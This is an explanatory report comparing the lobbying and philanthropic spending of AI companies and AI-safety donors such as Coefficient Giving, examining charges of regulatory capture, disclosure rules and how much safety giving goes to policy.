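# Industry and safety-philanthropy spending on AI policy: what the comparison shows about capture

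## What is the charge of capture, and why is it answered with spending totals?

Technology companies and philanthropists both spend money to influence how the United States regulates artificial intelligence (AI). The companies, along with their chip suppliers and investors, pay lobbyists, back candidates and fund research. The philanthropists worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and fund think tanks, fellowships and advocacy meant to reduce that risk. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics have accused both sides of "capture", which roughly means bending public rules toward a private interest.

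The best-known version of the charge against the donors is Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published in October 2023. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created the year before. Three senators who led on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed that the government license advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 statute that lets nonprofits cover such salaries. The critics Bordelon interviewed feared that the fellows would pull Congress toward long-term risks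 and away from rules on the harms of existing systems, and that licensing would favour the few leading labs able to comply with it.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon answered the charge in the same article. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that the organisation had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows, and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Bordelon had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy spoke of considering candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also professed to value ideological diversity. These answers had little to do with spending totals, but Zwetsloot added that government offices need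 their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. Outsiders soon made a similar argument with numbers.

Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) compared the fellowships with corporate lobbying in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, 5% more than the year before. Lazzaro treats the fellowships and the lobbying as two cases of the same problem, a government open to special interests, and does not use the figure to defend Open Philanthropy. But the comparison can also be used as a rebuttal, by asking why a dozen fellows should cause alarm when five companies spend that much.

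The Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* makes the rebuttal most plainly. It answers a later Politico story about two AI safety groups that had each spent $100,000 on lobbying in one quarter. The magazine projected that spending over a year, added the lobbying of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and arrived at just under $1 million. It compared this with $957 million, a 2023 total from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics. The magazine concedes that the larger figure covers lobbying on every subject. It assumes that a fifth of the money concerned AI, a share for which it gives no source, and still finds the safety groups outspent 200 to one.

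The Future of Life Institute's own US policy specialist, Hamza Chaudhry, gave a lower estimate in a 2024 TIME article by Will Henshall, which Espiritdescali reposted online. He said large technology companies outspent civil society by "five to one, ten to one". He counted academia and every kind of nonprofit as civil society, so the two estimates do not measure the same thing. The 451 organisations that OpenSecrets found lobbying on AI in 2023 were not all companies opposed to regulation. Henshall reported that they ranged from OpenAI and Anthropic to Visa, the NAACP and Yale University.

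### What counts as capture

In economics the idea goes back to George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). His examples included occupational licensing. Firms already in a market want rules that keep newcomers out, and they have more reason to fight for those rules than any single consumer has to oppose them. Critics of AI licensing have this mechanism in mind.

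Much of the later work on capture kept Stigler's picture of politics as a market. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes the core of this picture as the idea that policymakers are for sale and that policy goes to those most interested in buying it and most able to. This helps explain why people answer the charge of capture with spending totals. If policy goes to the highest bidder, a group that spends a hundredth of what its rivals spend cannot have bought much.

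Other accounts of capture leave more room for influence that takes little spending. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the economic research and separates a broad sense of capture, in which special interests affect any kind of state action, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that oversee them. The models it reviews include revolving doors between government and industry, lobbying that works by supplying information, and outright pressure. In the broad sense, almost any interest group that gets something from government has captured it, including safety donors, so the charge is easy to prove but not very damaging.

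Carpenter and Moss want a much harder test. Anyone who alleges capture should set out a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy moved away from it and toward the special interest, and show that the special interest acted on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that somebody had a motive or benefited is not enough. They give a cautionary example from 1892, when the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because with age it would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted. Carpenter and Moss think proof of industry's role remains elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct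 airline regulator that is the closest US case to meeting the full test.

By that standard, Politico in October 2023 had evidence of access and possible motive. Congress had passed no law regulating AI developers that anyone could have distorted. The lack of a law also makes it hard to establish the public-interest baseline. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from statutes Congress has enacted, so that capture means pulling policy away from a statute's purpose. That method is of little use without a statute, and experts do not agree on a substitute. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy specialists about what regulation should achieve. They named 14 distinct goals, although harm prevention came up in 15 of the interviews.

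Carpenter and Moss write mostly about capture by industry, but in a footnote they allow that activists could capture a regulation too, for instance by valuing safety or the environment more than the public does. This makes room for a charge of philanthropic capture, which is that private giving steers public policy toward the donor's priorities without public accountability. A donor's lack of a profit motive, which Levine stressed, would therefore not by itself rule out capture.

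Capture can also work by removing rules. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when firms get regulation weakened below what the law intended or the public interest requires. One tool they mention is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Most of the specialists Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared this outcome, weak regulation or none, more than they feared rules that shut out competitors. Most also thought US policy on general-purpose AI was not yet captured.

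Two further mechanisms, cultural capture and information capture, matter a good deal for fellowships. In cultural capture, officials absorb a group's outlook because they share its background, move in its networks or defer to its status. In information capture, a group sets the agenda, controls which facts reach an office, or floods it with more material than it can check. A Senate office with no technical staff could be open to both, whoever pays the expert who advises it. Wei and colleagues heard about industry agenda-setting in 15 of their 17 interviews, and about cultural capture through status in seven.

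Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, build a longer catalogue, of 27 mechanisms, and find 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They include industry's hold on academic research, through sponsored doctorates, joint appointments and conference funding. Their count describes what journalists reported; they say themselves that it does not measure how much capture occurs. Both studies also treat capture as something that industry does, which puts philanthropists outside the frame from the start, even though paying for experts and academics is just what Bordelon's critics complained of. (Wei was a fellow at RAND, one of the think tanks that Open Philanthropy funds.)

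Whether people call a process captured may depend as much on whether they lost as on what happened. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) asked interest groups about 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration. Groups that took part in the same process disagreed about whether it had been captured, even when given a common definition, and those that hadn't gotten what they wanted were more likely to say it had. This is a reason to be wary of the accusation from either side of the AI debate.

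### Four charges in one word

Bordelon's sources made different complaints, some of them about sheer influence. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said of Open Philanthropy's network that "they're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology". Raji was comparing it with a loose alliance of civil rights and consumer groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, which had just held its own briefing on Capitol Hill. The comparison was with other nonprofits and did not involve Google's lobbying budget. Still, a spending total addresses the charge of outsized influence more directly than it addresses the other complaints.

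A different accusation is that the donors stand to gain. Bordelon listed many ties between them and AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Moskovitz answered that any return from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy, and Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. The link between these ties and policy is also less clear than the critics suggested, because Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing that June. But if the accusation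 were true, the usual comparison of industry and philanthropic spending would fail, because the donors' money would count as industry spending.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was more worried about attention, because Congress might legislate on AI once and then move on. "And if you only have one shot, what do you do?" he asked. On this view, talk of extinction crowds out bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy even if everyone involved is sincere and nobody profits. A RAND spokesperson replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. They disagree about how scarce legislators' attention is, and neither offered evidence on that.

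The charge also concerns accountability. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that the route through Horizon seemed to mask where the fellows came from, and wanted "full disclosure". Bordelon also reported that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients of an email to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the draft was not final. Someone could accept every policy the donors favour and still object to unelected people promoting those policies in this way. That objection would apply even if the budget were small, and to fellows funded by a company as much as to those funded by a foundation.

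### What the law makes each side disclose

Spending totals are also attractive because US law requires some of them to be disclosed. Which figures must be disclosed depends on the legal form of the spending.

| Vehicle | What it may do | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | Press federal officials on laws and rules, with no spending cap | Quarterly reports with total spending, topics and lobbyists' names, but no split of the money by topic |
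| Super PAC | Raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but not give to candidates or coordinate with them | Donors and spending, in reports to the Federal Election Commission |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Research, teach and lobby within tight limits; no campaigning | An annual tax return with spending and grants, usually without donors' names |
| Private foundation, a 501(c)(3) that typically has one main donor or family behind it | Make grants; almost no lobbying and no campaigning | An annual tax return that lists each grant and the large donors |
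| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Lobby freely, and campaign if that is not its main activity | An annual tax return, in most cases without donors' names |
| Limited liability company (LLC) used for giving | Give to charities or political groups, or invest for profit | No public report of its giving; a gift surfaces only if the recipient must report it |

The two sides quote figures for different kinds of spending. Lazzaro's $69 million is registered lobbying. The Horizon fellows' salaries came from a grant, so no lobbying report includes them, even if a fellow helps draft a bill. Lobbying reports also omit a good deal of corporate money. The legal definition of lobbying covers only direct discussion of specific laws or regulations, so the reported totals probably understate what technology companies spend on influencing lawmakers, Chaudhry told Henshall. The totals exclude company gifts to think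 tanks and, usually, advertising campaigns.

Money can also pass through more than one organization. A super PAC must name its donors, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4), the public may learn only that group's name. For years, Open Philanthropy was an LLC that recommended grants, while Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, paid much of the money. Open Philanthropy also published a database of most of its grants, which the law does not require of an LLC.

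### The main spenders

On the industry side:

- Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.
- Alphabet, Google's parent, had 88 lobbyists in early 2026 by Fortune's (2026) count, about one for every six members of Congress.
- Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia also spend millions of dollars a year on lobbying.
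- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a newer presence, and its president, Greg Brockman, is a large political donor in his own right.
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, backs the super PAC network Leading the Future together with Brockman and others, as Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes. By February 2026 the network was advertising a war chest of $125 million, Sludge (2026) reported.

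On the safety side:

- Coefficient Giving is the largest donor. It is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour.
- The Future of Life Institute lobbies on AI under its own name.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying partner of a nonprofit that organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk and received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.
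- Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is the main pro-safety group in elections.

Anthropic doesn't fit well in either list. It develops and sells frontier AI and lobbies, as its competitors do. It is also the only large funder of Public First Action that *The Influence Machine* could confirm. It gave $20 million on the condition that none of it go toward influencing federal elections.

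## How much do AI companies and safety groups each spend on lobbying?

Registered lobbying is the easiest spending to compare, because large companies like Nvidia and small nonprofits file the same quarterly report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. By this measure the companies spend far more than the safety groups, and no reasonable correction reverses that. The size of the gap is harder to determine, because much of the companies' lobbying has nothing to do with AI and the organisations that add up the filings get different totals.

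### The companies

Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined total of nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022. Nvidia resumed federal lobbying only that December, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no federal lobbyists that year. The table gives each company's spending since then, in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
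| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 19.0 (January–September) |
| Amazon | 17.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 4.4 (January–March) |
| Alphabet | 12.0 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 6.5 (January–June) |
| Microsoft | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 5 (January–June) |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 (April–June) |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 (January–June) |
| Anthropic | 0.2 | under 1 | 3.1 | 3.5 (January–June) |

Most of the figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). The 2025 figures for the four largest companies come from Bloomberg's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The figures for Nvidia, and for OpenAI in 2025, come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics. Its running total for Nvidia leaves about $600,000 for 2023, including that first December.

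Anthropic's early figures are the least certain. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic began lobbying in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) dates the start to March 2024. Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025) gives $250,000 for the last quarter of 2024. According to the Examiner, Anthropic's spending had risen every quarter up to then, so its 2024 total was under $1 million. The 2025 figure comes from Bloomberg Government, as reported by Quartz (2026).

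Meta's total for 2026 combines $7.1 million in the first quarter (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026), nearly $6 million in the second (Issue One), and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Amazon's figure also comes from Axios, and Nvidia's comes from Issue One. The half-year figures come from the Financial Times, as reported by the Norwegian site Digi.no in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

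The tech giants' lobbying spending grew less in 2024 than headlines suggest. Axios's figures for nine tech companies show a rise of about 9%, from $78.5 million in 2023 to $85.6 million in 2024. The five giants alone went from about $68 million to $71 million, hardly more than they spent in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Axios reported a rise of about a quarter, from $68 million to $85.6 million, but its 2023 figure seems to cover only the five giants, while its 2024 figure covers all nine companies.

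Between 2023 and 2025, the four largest companies in the table raised their combined lobbying spending by $8.5 million, and Meta accounted for $7 million of that. Meta had plenty to lobby about besides AI, including the Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate 91 to 3 and then died in the House at the end of 2024 (Minkin, *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums*). Meta still spends more than any of its peers, but it spent slightly less in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

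Lobbying spending has grown most steeply at companies whose main business is AI. Nvidia's rose nearly eightfold in 2025, while it was pressing for permission to sell advanced chips to China. OpenAI's grew more than tenfold in two years. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and it overtook Nvidia in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, and at about $37 million since the start of 2024. Roughly half of that $37 million was spent in 2026.

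POGO's figures do not match the others, however. It describes the third quarter as 23% above the second, which implies about $6.1 million for the second, but Issue One's second-quarter figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted some money twice. A company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include its payments to outside firms in its report, and those firms report the same payments as income, so adding the two sets of reports together counts those payments twice. If POGO did this, the trend it describes could still be right, but the $37 million would be too high.

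Alphabet's 2025 lobbying total is $13.1 million in Bloomberg's count and $16.6 million in Issue One's, a difference larger than OpenAI's entire lobbying spending that year. Microsoft's two totals differ by about $700,000. Industry totals depend even more on which companies are counted. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) is the source of the common claim that top technology companies spent more than $100 million in 2025. Issue One counted eight companies, not including Amazon, and got $71 million for the same year.

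### The safety groups

Issue One and POGO add up lobbying spending by companies, and Issue One also includes their trade associations. For the safety groups, one has to add up individual filings, and the results are less complete.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates AI regulation, registered to lobby in March 2024. Its filing for the third quarter of that year, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), reports $230,000 in lobbying spending and lists two lobbyists. One had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and the other had been chief economist of a Senate committee. The nonprofit's spending was close to the $250,000 that Anthropic spent in the following quarter, and a little less than half of the $510,000 that OpenAI spent. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly spending had risen to nearly $2 million.

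Americans for Responsible Innovation has also grown. Legis1, a legislative tracking service, reported that the group had hired an outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, to join a team "backed by $2.81 million in spending". Legis1 does not give the period, but the figure more likely seems to cover everything since March 2024, which would make the average quarter only a little above the $230,000 of late 2024. If it covers a single year, the group nearly matched OpenAI's 2025 total. Legis1 also places the group in a "middle lane" between industry and those who warn of existential risk, so not everyone would count all of this as safety money.

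Coefficient Giving's lobbying affiliate kept the old name, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. According to Legis1, two reports for the second quarter of 2026 each show that the fund spent $110,000 with the lobbying firm Kyle House Group. Both list the same four lobbyists, so one may duplicate or correct the other. Neither describes an area of interest, and because Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and other causes, some or all of this lobbying may have been unrelated to AI.

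The Technoskeptic projects just under $1 million a year in lobbying spending for the Future of Life Institute and two smaller groups. The figures given so far add up to a minimum for safety groups, because they leave out other organisations that should be counted. These include Encode, ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems and that Legis1 mentions as lobbying on AI governance.

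A generous estimate would assume that ten safety groups each spent at the rate Americans for Responsible Innovation did in late 2024. Together they would spend $9.2 million a year, about a third of what Meta spent in 2025 and about an eighth of what the seven companies in the table spent. That is fairly close to the $11 million that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in 2025. The safety groups' lobbying is small next to Big Tech's on any plausible assumption, but it may not be small next to that of companies that do little except AI. The second comparison could be fairer if most of Big Tech's lobbying concerns other things.

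### How much of the money is about AI?

The filings aren't enough to determine that, because they don't split spending by topic. The 2024 filing by Americans for Responsible Innovation, for instance, lists three issue areas (computer industry, science and technology, and the budget) with the same two lobbyists under each, but gives only a combined total of $230,000. The lack of a split doesn't matter in this case, since all three entries are about AI.

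For a large company it matters a great deal. Cain Hillier, a researcher at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, gives an example in *Feeling the Elephant*. In the last quarter of 2024 Microsoft paid a Washington firm called West Front Strategies $60,000. The subjects in the firm's report included AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance, antitrust, two patent bills and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Nobody outside can tell whether AI took up most of the lobbyists' time or came up in passing. (One of the lobbyists, as it happens, had also worked for Klobuchar.)

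Other companies' reports also mix AI with other issues. Google lobbied on at least a dozen AI and child safety bills in the last quarter of 2025, and Apple lobbied on patents, copyright and its App Store as well as AI, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). ByteDance spent $10.2 million in 2024, while it was fighting a law that would force it to sell TikTok or see the app banned, and some totals quoted as AI lobbying include that money.

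Anthropic makes only AI, but it lobbies on more than AI regulation. In early 2025 it talked to lawmakers about export controls, national security and procurement standards. In the first quarter of 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, it spent more than four times as much on lobbying as it had a year earlier. Companies must list subjects and bills in their filings, but they do not have to state whether they support or oppose a bill. That makes it hard to accept the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, and one of the three companies in its total is Anthropic, whose place in the comparison is disputed.

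Hillier tried to get around the problem by downloading filings from the Senate's database and sorting them by theme, but many of the results were irrelevant. "Safety" turned up in filings about protecting children from harmful content as well as in filings about misaligned AI. A search for federal preemption was nearly useless, because the issue became important for AI only in mid-2025, and almost all of the earlier filings it found concerned financial institutions. Hillier's impression was that the big technology companies file the most, followed by venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and industry bodies such as the Business Software Alliance. But Hillier describes this as a few hours' work with mixed results, and the number of filings is a poor guide to effort.

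The best-known dollar estimate comes from Bloomberg Government, a news and data service. Its *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Bloomberg searched the reports of outside lobbying firms for keywords and added up the income on every report that matched. It counted all of a report's income even if AI was only one of ten subjects mentioned, so Microsoft's $60,000 to West Front Strategies would be counted in full. The keywords also cover technologies well beyond the systems that safety groups worry about, including "internet of things", "smart glasses" and "autonomous cars".

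Those choices make the figure too high, but two omissions lower it. Bloomberg left out the reports that companies file for their own lobbying, and the largest companies have big in-house teams. The figure also excludes fees for consultants who shape a company's message but don't register to lobby for it. For example, Bloomberg reports that the defence company TurbineOne works with Forbes Tate Partners on its AI messaging without any disclosure of what it pays. There is no good way to tell whether the errors cancel out.

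Some of the $130 million came from groups representing copyright holders, which often want tighter rules for AI companies, though for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect its members' copyrights, spent more than $1 million. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. Treating the whole sum as industry money and dividing it by what the safety groups spend would therefore be a mistake.

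The Bloomberg figures are also hard to compare over time. Bloomberg reported that lobbying firms took in a record $37.2 million for AI work in the fourth quarter of 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) then reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That increase implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is higher than the record reported for the end of that year. The later analysis must therefore use a wider count, so the jump from $37 million to $53 million isn't evidence of a sudden boom.

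Counting lobbyists avoids the problem of dividing up spending, but it has a similar weakness, because someone who raised AI once for a hospital chain counts as much as someone who works on nothing else for OpenAI. *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, searched lobbying disclosures for AI and variations of the term. It found that more than 3,500 people had lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than three years before. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reported that they worked overwhelmingly for corporate interests. Some of the increase since 2022 is surely relabelling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, told Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that anyone already lobbying on tech policy had "probably rebranded" themselves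 as an AI lobbyist.

Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists between April and June 2026, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Thirty-one worked for two or more of the six companies. These lobbyists cover all of the companies' interests, not just AI, but even a tenth of them would greatly outnumber the two that Americans for Responsible Innovation listed in 2024 or the four at Kyle House Group.

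The filings can neither confirm nor rule out the Technoskeptic's assumption that a fifth of lobbying concerns AI. The share has probably risen since. By October 2026, the current Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it, according to an American Action Forum count cited by POGO, and about half of them aimed to reduce harms from the technology. Nearly all of a safety group's total, meanwhile, is for AI. Comparing the two sides' full budgets therefore makes the gap look bigger than it is, but there is no defensible number to correct it by.

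### Trade groups, state capitals and Brussels

Companies also lobby through associations they belong to. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies, included this spending in *Tracking Big Tech's Lobbying Web* (2026). The report puts federal lobbying since 2020 at $1.3 billion for seven companies and the trade groups, think tanks and coalitions they help fund. That total is hard to interpret because it includes everything an association spends on lobbying, whatever the subject and whoever its other members are. It also includes amounts reported by outside firms, so some spending may again be counted twice. Associations devoted to technology spend modestly themselves. In the second quarter of 2026, TechNet reported $440,000 and NetChoice $60,000.

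Lobbying in the states matters because they have passed AI laws while Congress has not, but it is much harder to add up because each state sets its own disclosure rules. ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies to disclose their lobbying, cites an analysis of one company's state filings in which 25 of 48 states did not reveal the amounts spent. ICCR also complains that Nvidia, which lobbies in the states and in Washington, names four trade associations it supports but does not disclose how much of its payments to them goes to lobbying. Safety groups that work in state capitals fall under the same uneven rules, so a national total for either side would have to omit much of the country or rely on guesses.

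A lobbying total is available for Brussels, but only for the industry. Technology companies spent €151 million ($177 million) on lobbying the European Union in 2025, 55% more than in 2021, according to a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) reports the figure. Bloomberg counted much less in Washington for the same year, $109 million, but the difference probably reflects the longer list of companies in the Brussels total more than a greater lobbying effort there. Like the Washington totals, the Brussels figure covers lobbying on every subject, not just AI.

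## How much do safety donors give, and how much of it goes to policy?

Safety donors spend a small part of their money on lobbying and give most of it out as grants. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to its AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These are the organisation's own figures, from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

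In March, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, hoped that AI giving would grow dramatically in 2026 but warned that it might not, because creating new organisations takes up so much staff time. By September the organisation had shortened its investigations and was making much larger grants. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new group that will research how to make AI systems do what people intend. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

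Some of Coefficient Giving's commitments cover several years, so they don't show what it spends in one year. Its $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three years, and its $70 million or more for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, covers two. Berger expected Coefficient Giving to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of that was one $1 billion allocation to global health charities. Adding the more than $1 billion announced for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity brings the total above $2 billion, probably because Coefficient Giving will pay some of these commitments in later years.

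### Is policy inside the total?

Coefficient Giving's published figures don't settle how much of its giving goes to policy. It describes the totals as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", where fieldbuilding means training people and building up organisations to work on AI risk. Taken literally, that description excludes AI governance and policy, so policy grants would come on top of the $351 million and the $1 billion.

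Some evidence casts doubt on the literal reading. The same announcement gives Epoch's grant as an example of the expansion, and Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, was one of the two people who recommended that grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, he is also one of the leads of the fund that makes most of the AI grants. The spending figures also raise doubts. Berger's letter puts technical safety alone at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If both sets of figures use the same method, $122 million and $194 million went to other things. Little of the 2024 remainder can have gone to security, since *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) says that AI information security had lacked a clear internal owner in recent years. So either fieldbuilding took nearly all of the $122 million or the total includes some governance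 grants.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, added up Coefficient Giving's public grants for 2025 and got about $400 million, some $49 million more than the organisation's own total. Policy grants left out of the official figure could explain the gap. But the bulletin also counted a second fund, for reducing global catastrophic risks in general, and it describes its numbers as rough.

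The totals probably include some of the governance team's research grants and leave out at least some direct policy work. The 2026 figure may be even harder to interpret, because Coefficient Giving split the work that July. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney took over US AI policy, government relations and a fund for economic growth. Muehlhauser kept governance and international policy.

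### Which grants count as policy?

Safety donors' total giving shows how large the safety movement is, but assessing a charge of policy capture requires a narrower figure, the amount that goes to policy. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff define the sector broadly enough to include technical research, fundraising and policymaking, though they find its emphasis unusually technical.

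One workable rule is to count a grant as policy if its stated purpose is to influence or inform government decisions about AI, or to train and place people who will make those decisions. This excludes technical research, even if officials later use it. General support, which a recipient can spend as it likes, is classified by the recipient's main activity. The name of the team that made the grant isn't enough to classify it, because Coefficient Giving has invited technical projects as well as policy reports and legal analysis under its governance programme.

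Many grants are easy to classify as AI policy spending or not. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records $1.17 million for that group's work on AI policy and another $2.3 million for two think tanks' work on governance and policy. Both count, as does the $636,000 that Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* lists for AI governance papers, roundtables and policy briefings. A $484,000 grant to Langsikt, a Norwegian organisation, does not count because it pays for work on foreign aid policy.

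The Center for Responsible Innovation is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years for its general support, and describes the center's work as AI-related issue promotion, policy research and development, and educational programming. Some of that is research and some is closer to advocacy, and nobody can divide a general grant between the two after the fact, so counting only the advocacy would require a guess. But both aim at public decisions about AI, so the whole $3 million counts as policy spending.

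Benchmarks are a harder case for the rule. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's technical team spent roughly $25 million on tests of what AI agents can do. By March 2025, Berger reported, the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of them to measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or help create pandemics. One grant of about $829,000 paid a German university to test whether AI agents could work out the structure of organic molecules. The rule leaves this spending out because it is technical research. But an agency's choice of tests affects which dangers it notices, so a critic worried about information capture could reasonably count the whole $25 million.

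The decision about benchmarks matters more than most of the others put together. The clear policy grants above, plus the $3 million for the Center for Responsible Innovation and another $3 million for the research group GovAI, come to about $10 million, some of it spread over two years. These are far from all of the policy grants, but the benchmark decision involves two and a half times as much money.

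Epoch is also hard to classify, and it has more funding. It publishes data on AI progress that anyone can use, including policymakers, and the governance lead recommended its funding. But its stated work is measurement and economics, so it falls narrowly outside the rule. Counting it would add about $23 million a year.

Other grants can't be classified from their published descriptions. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5 million to spend at the RAND president's discretion, and RAND researches many subjects besides AI. Grants like this belong only in a high estimate.

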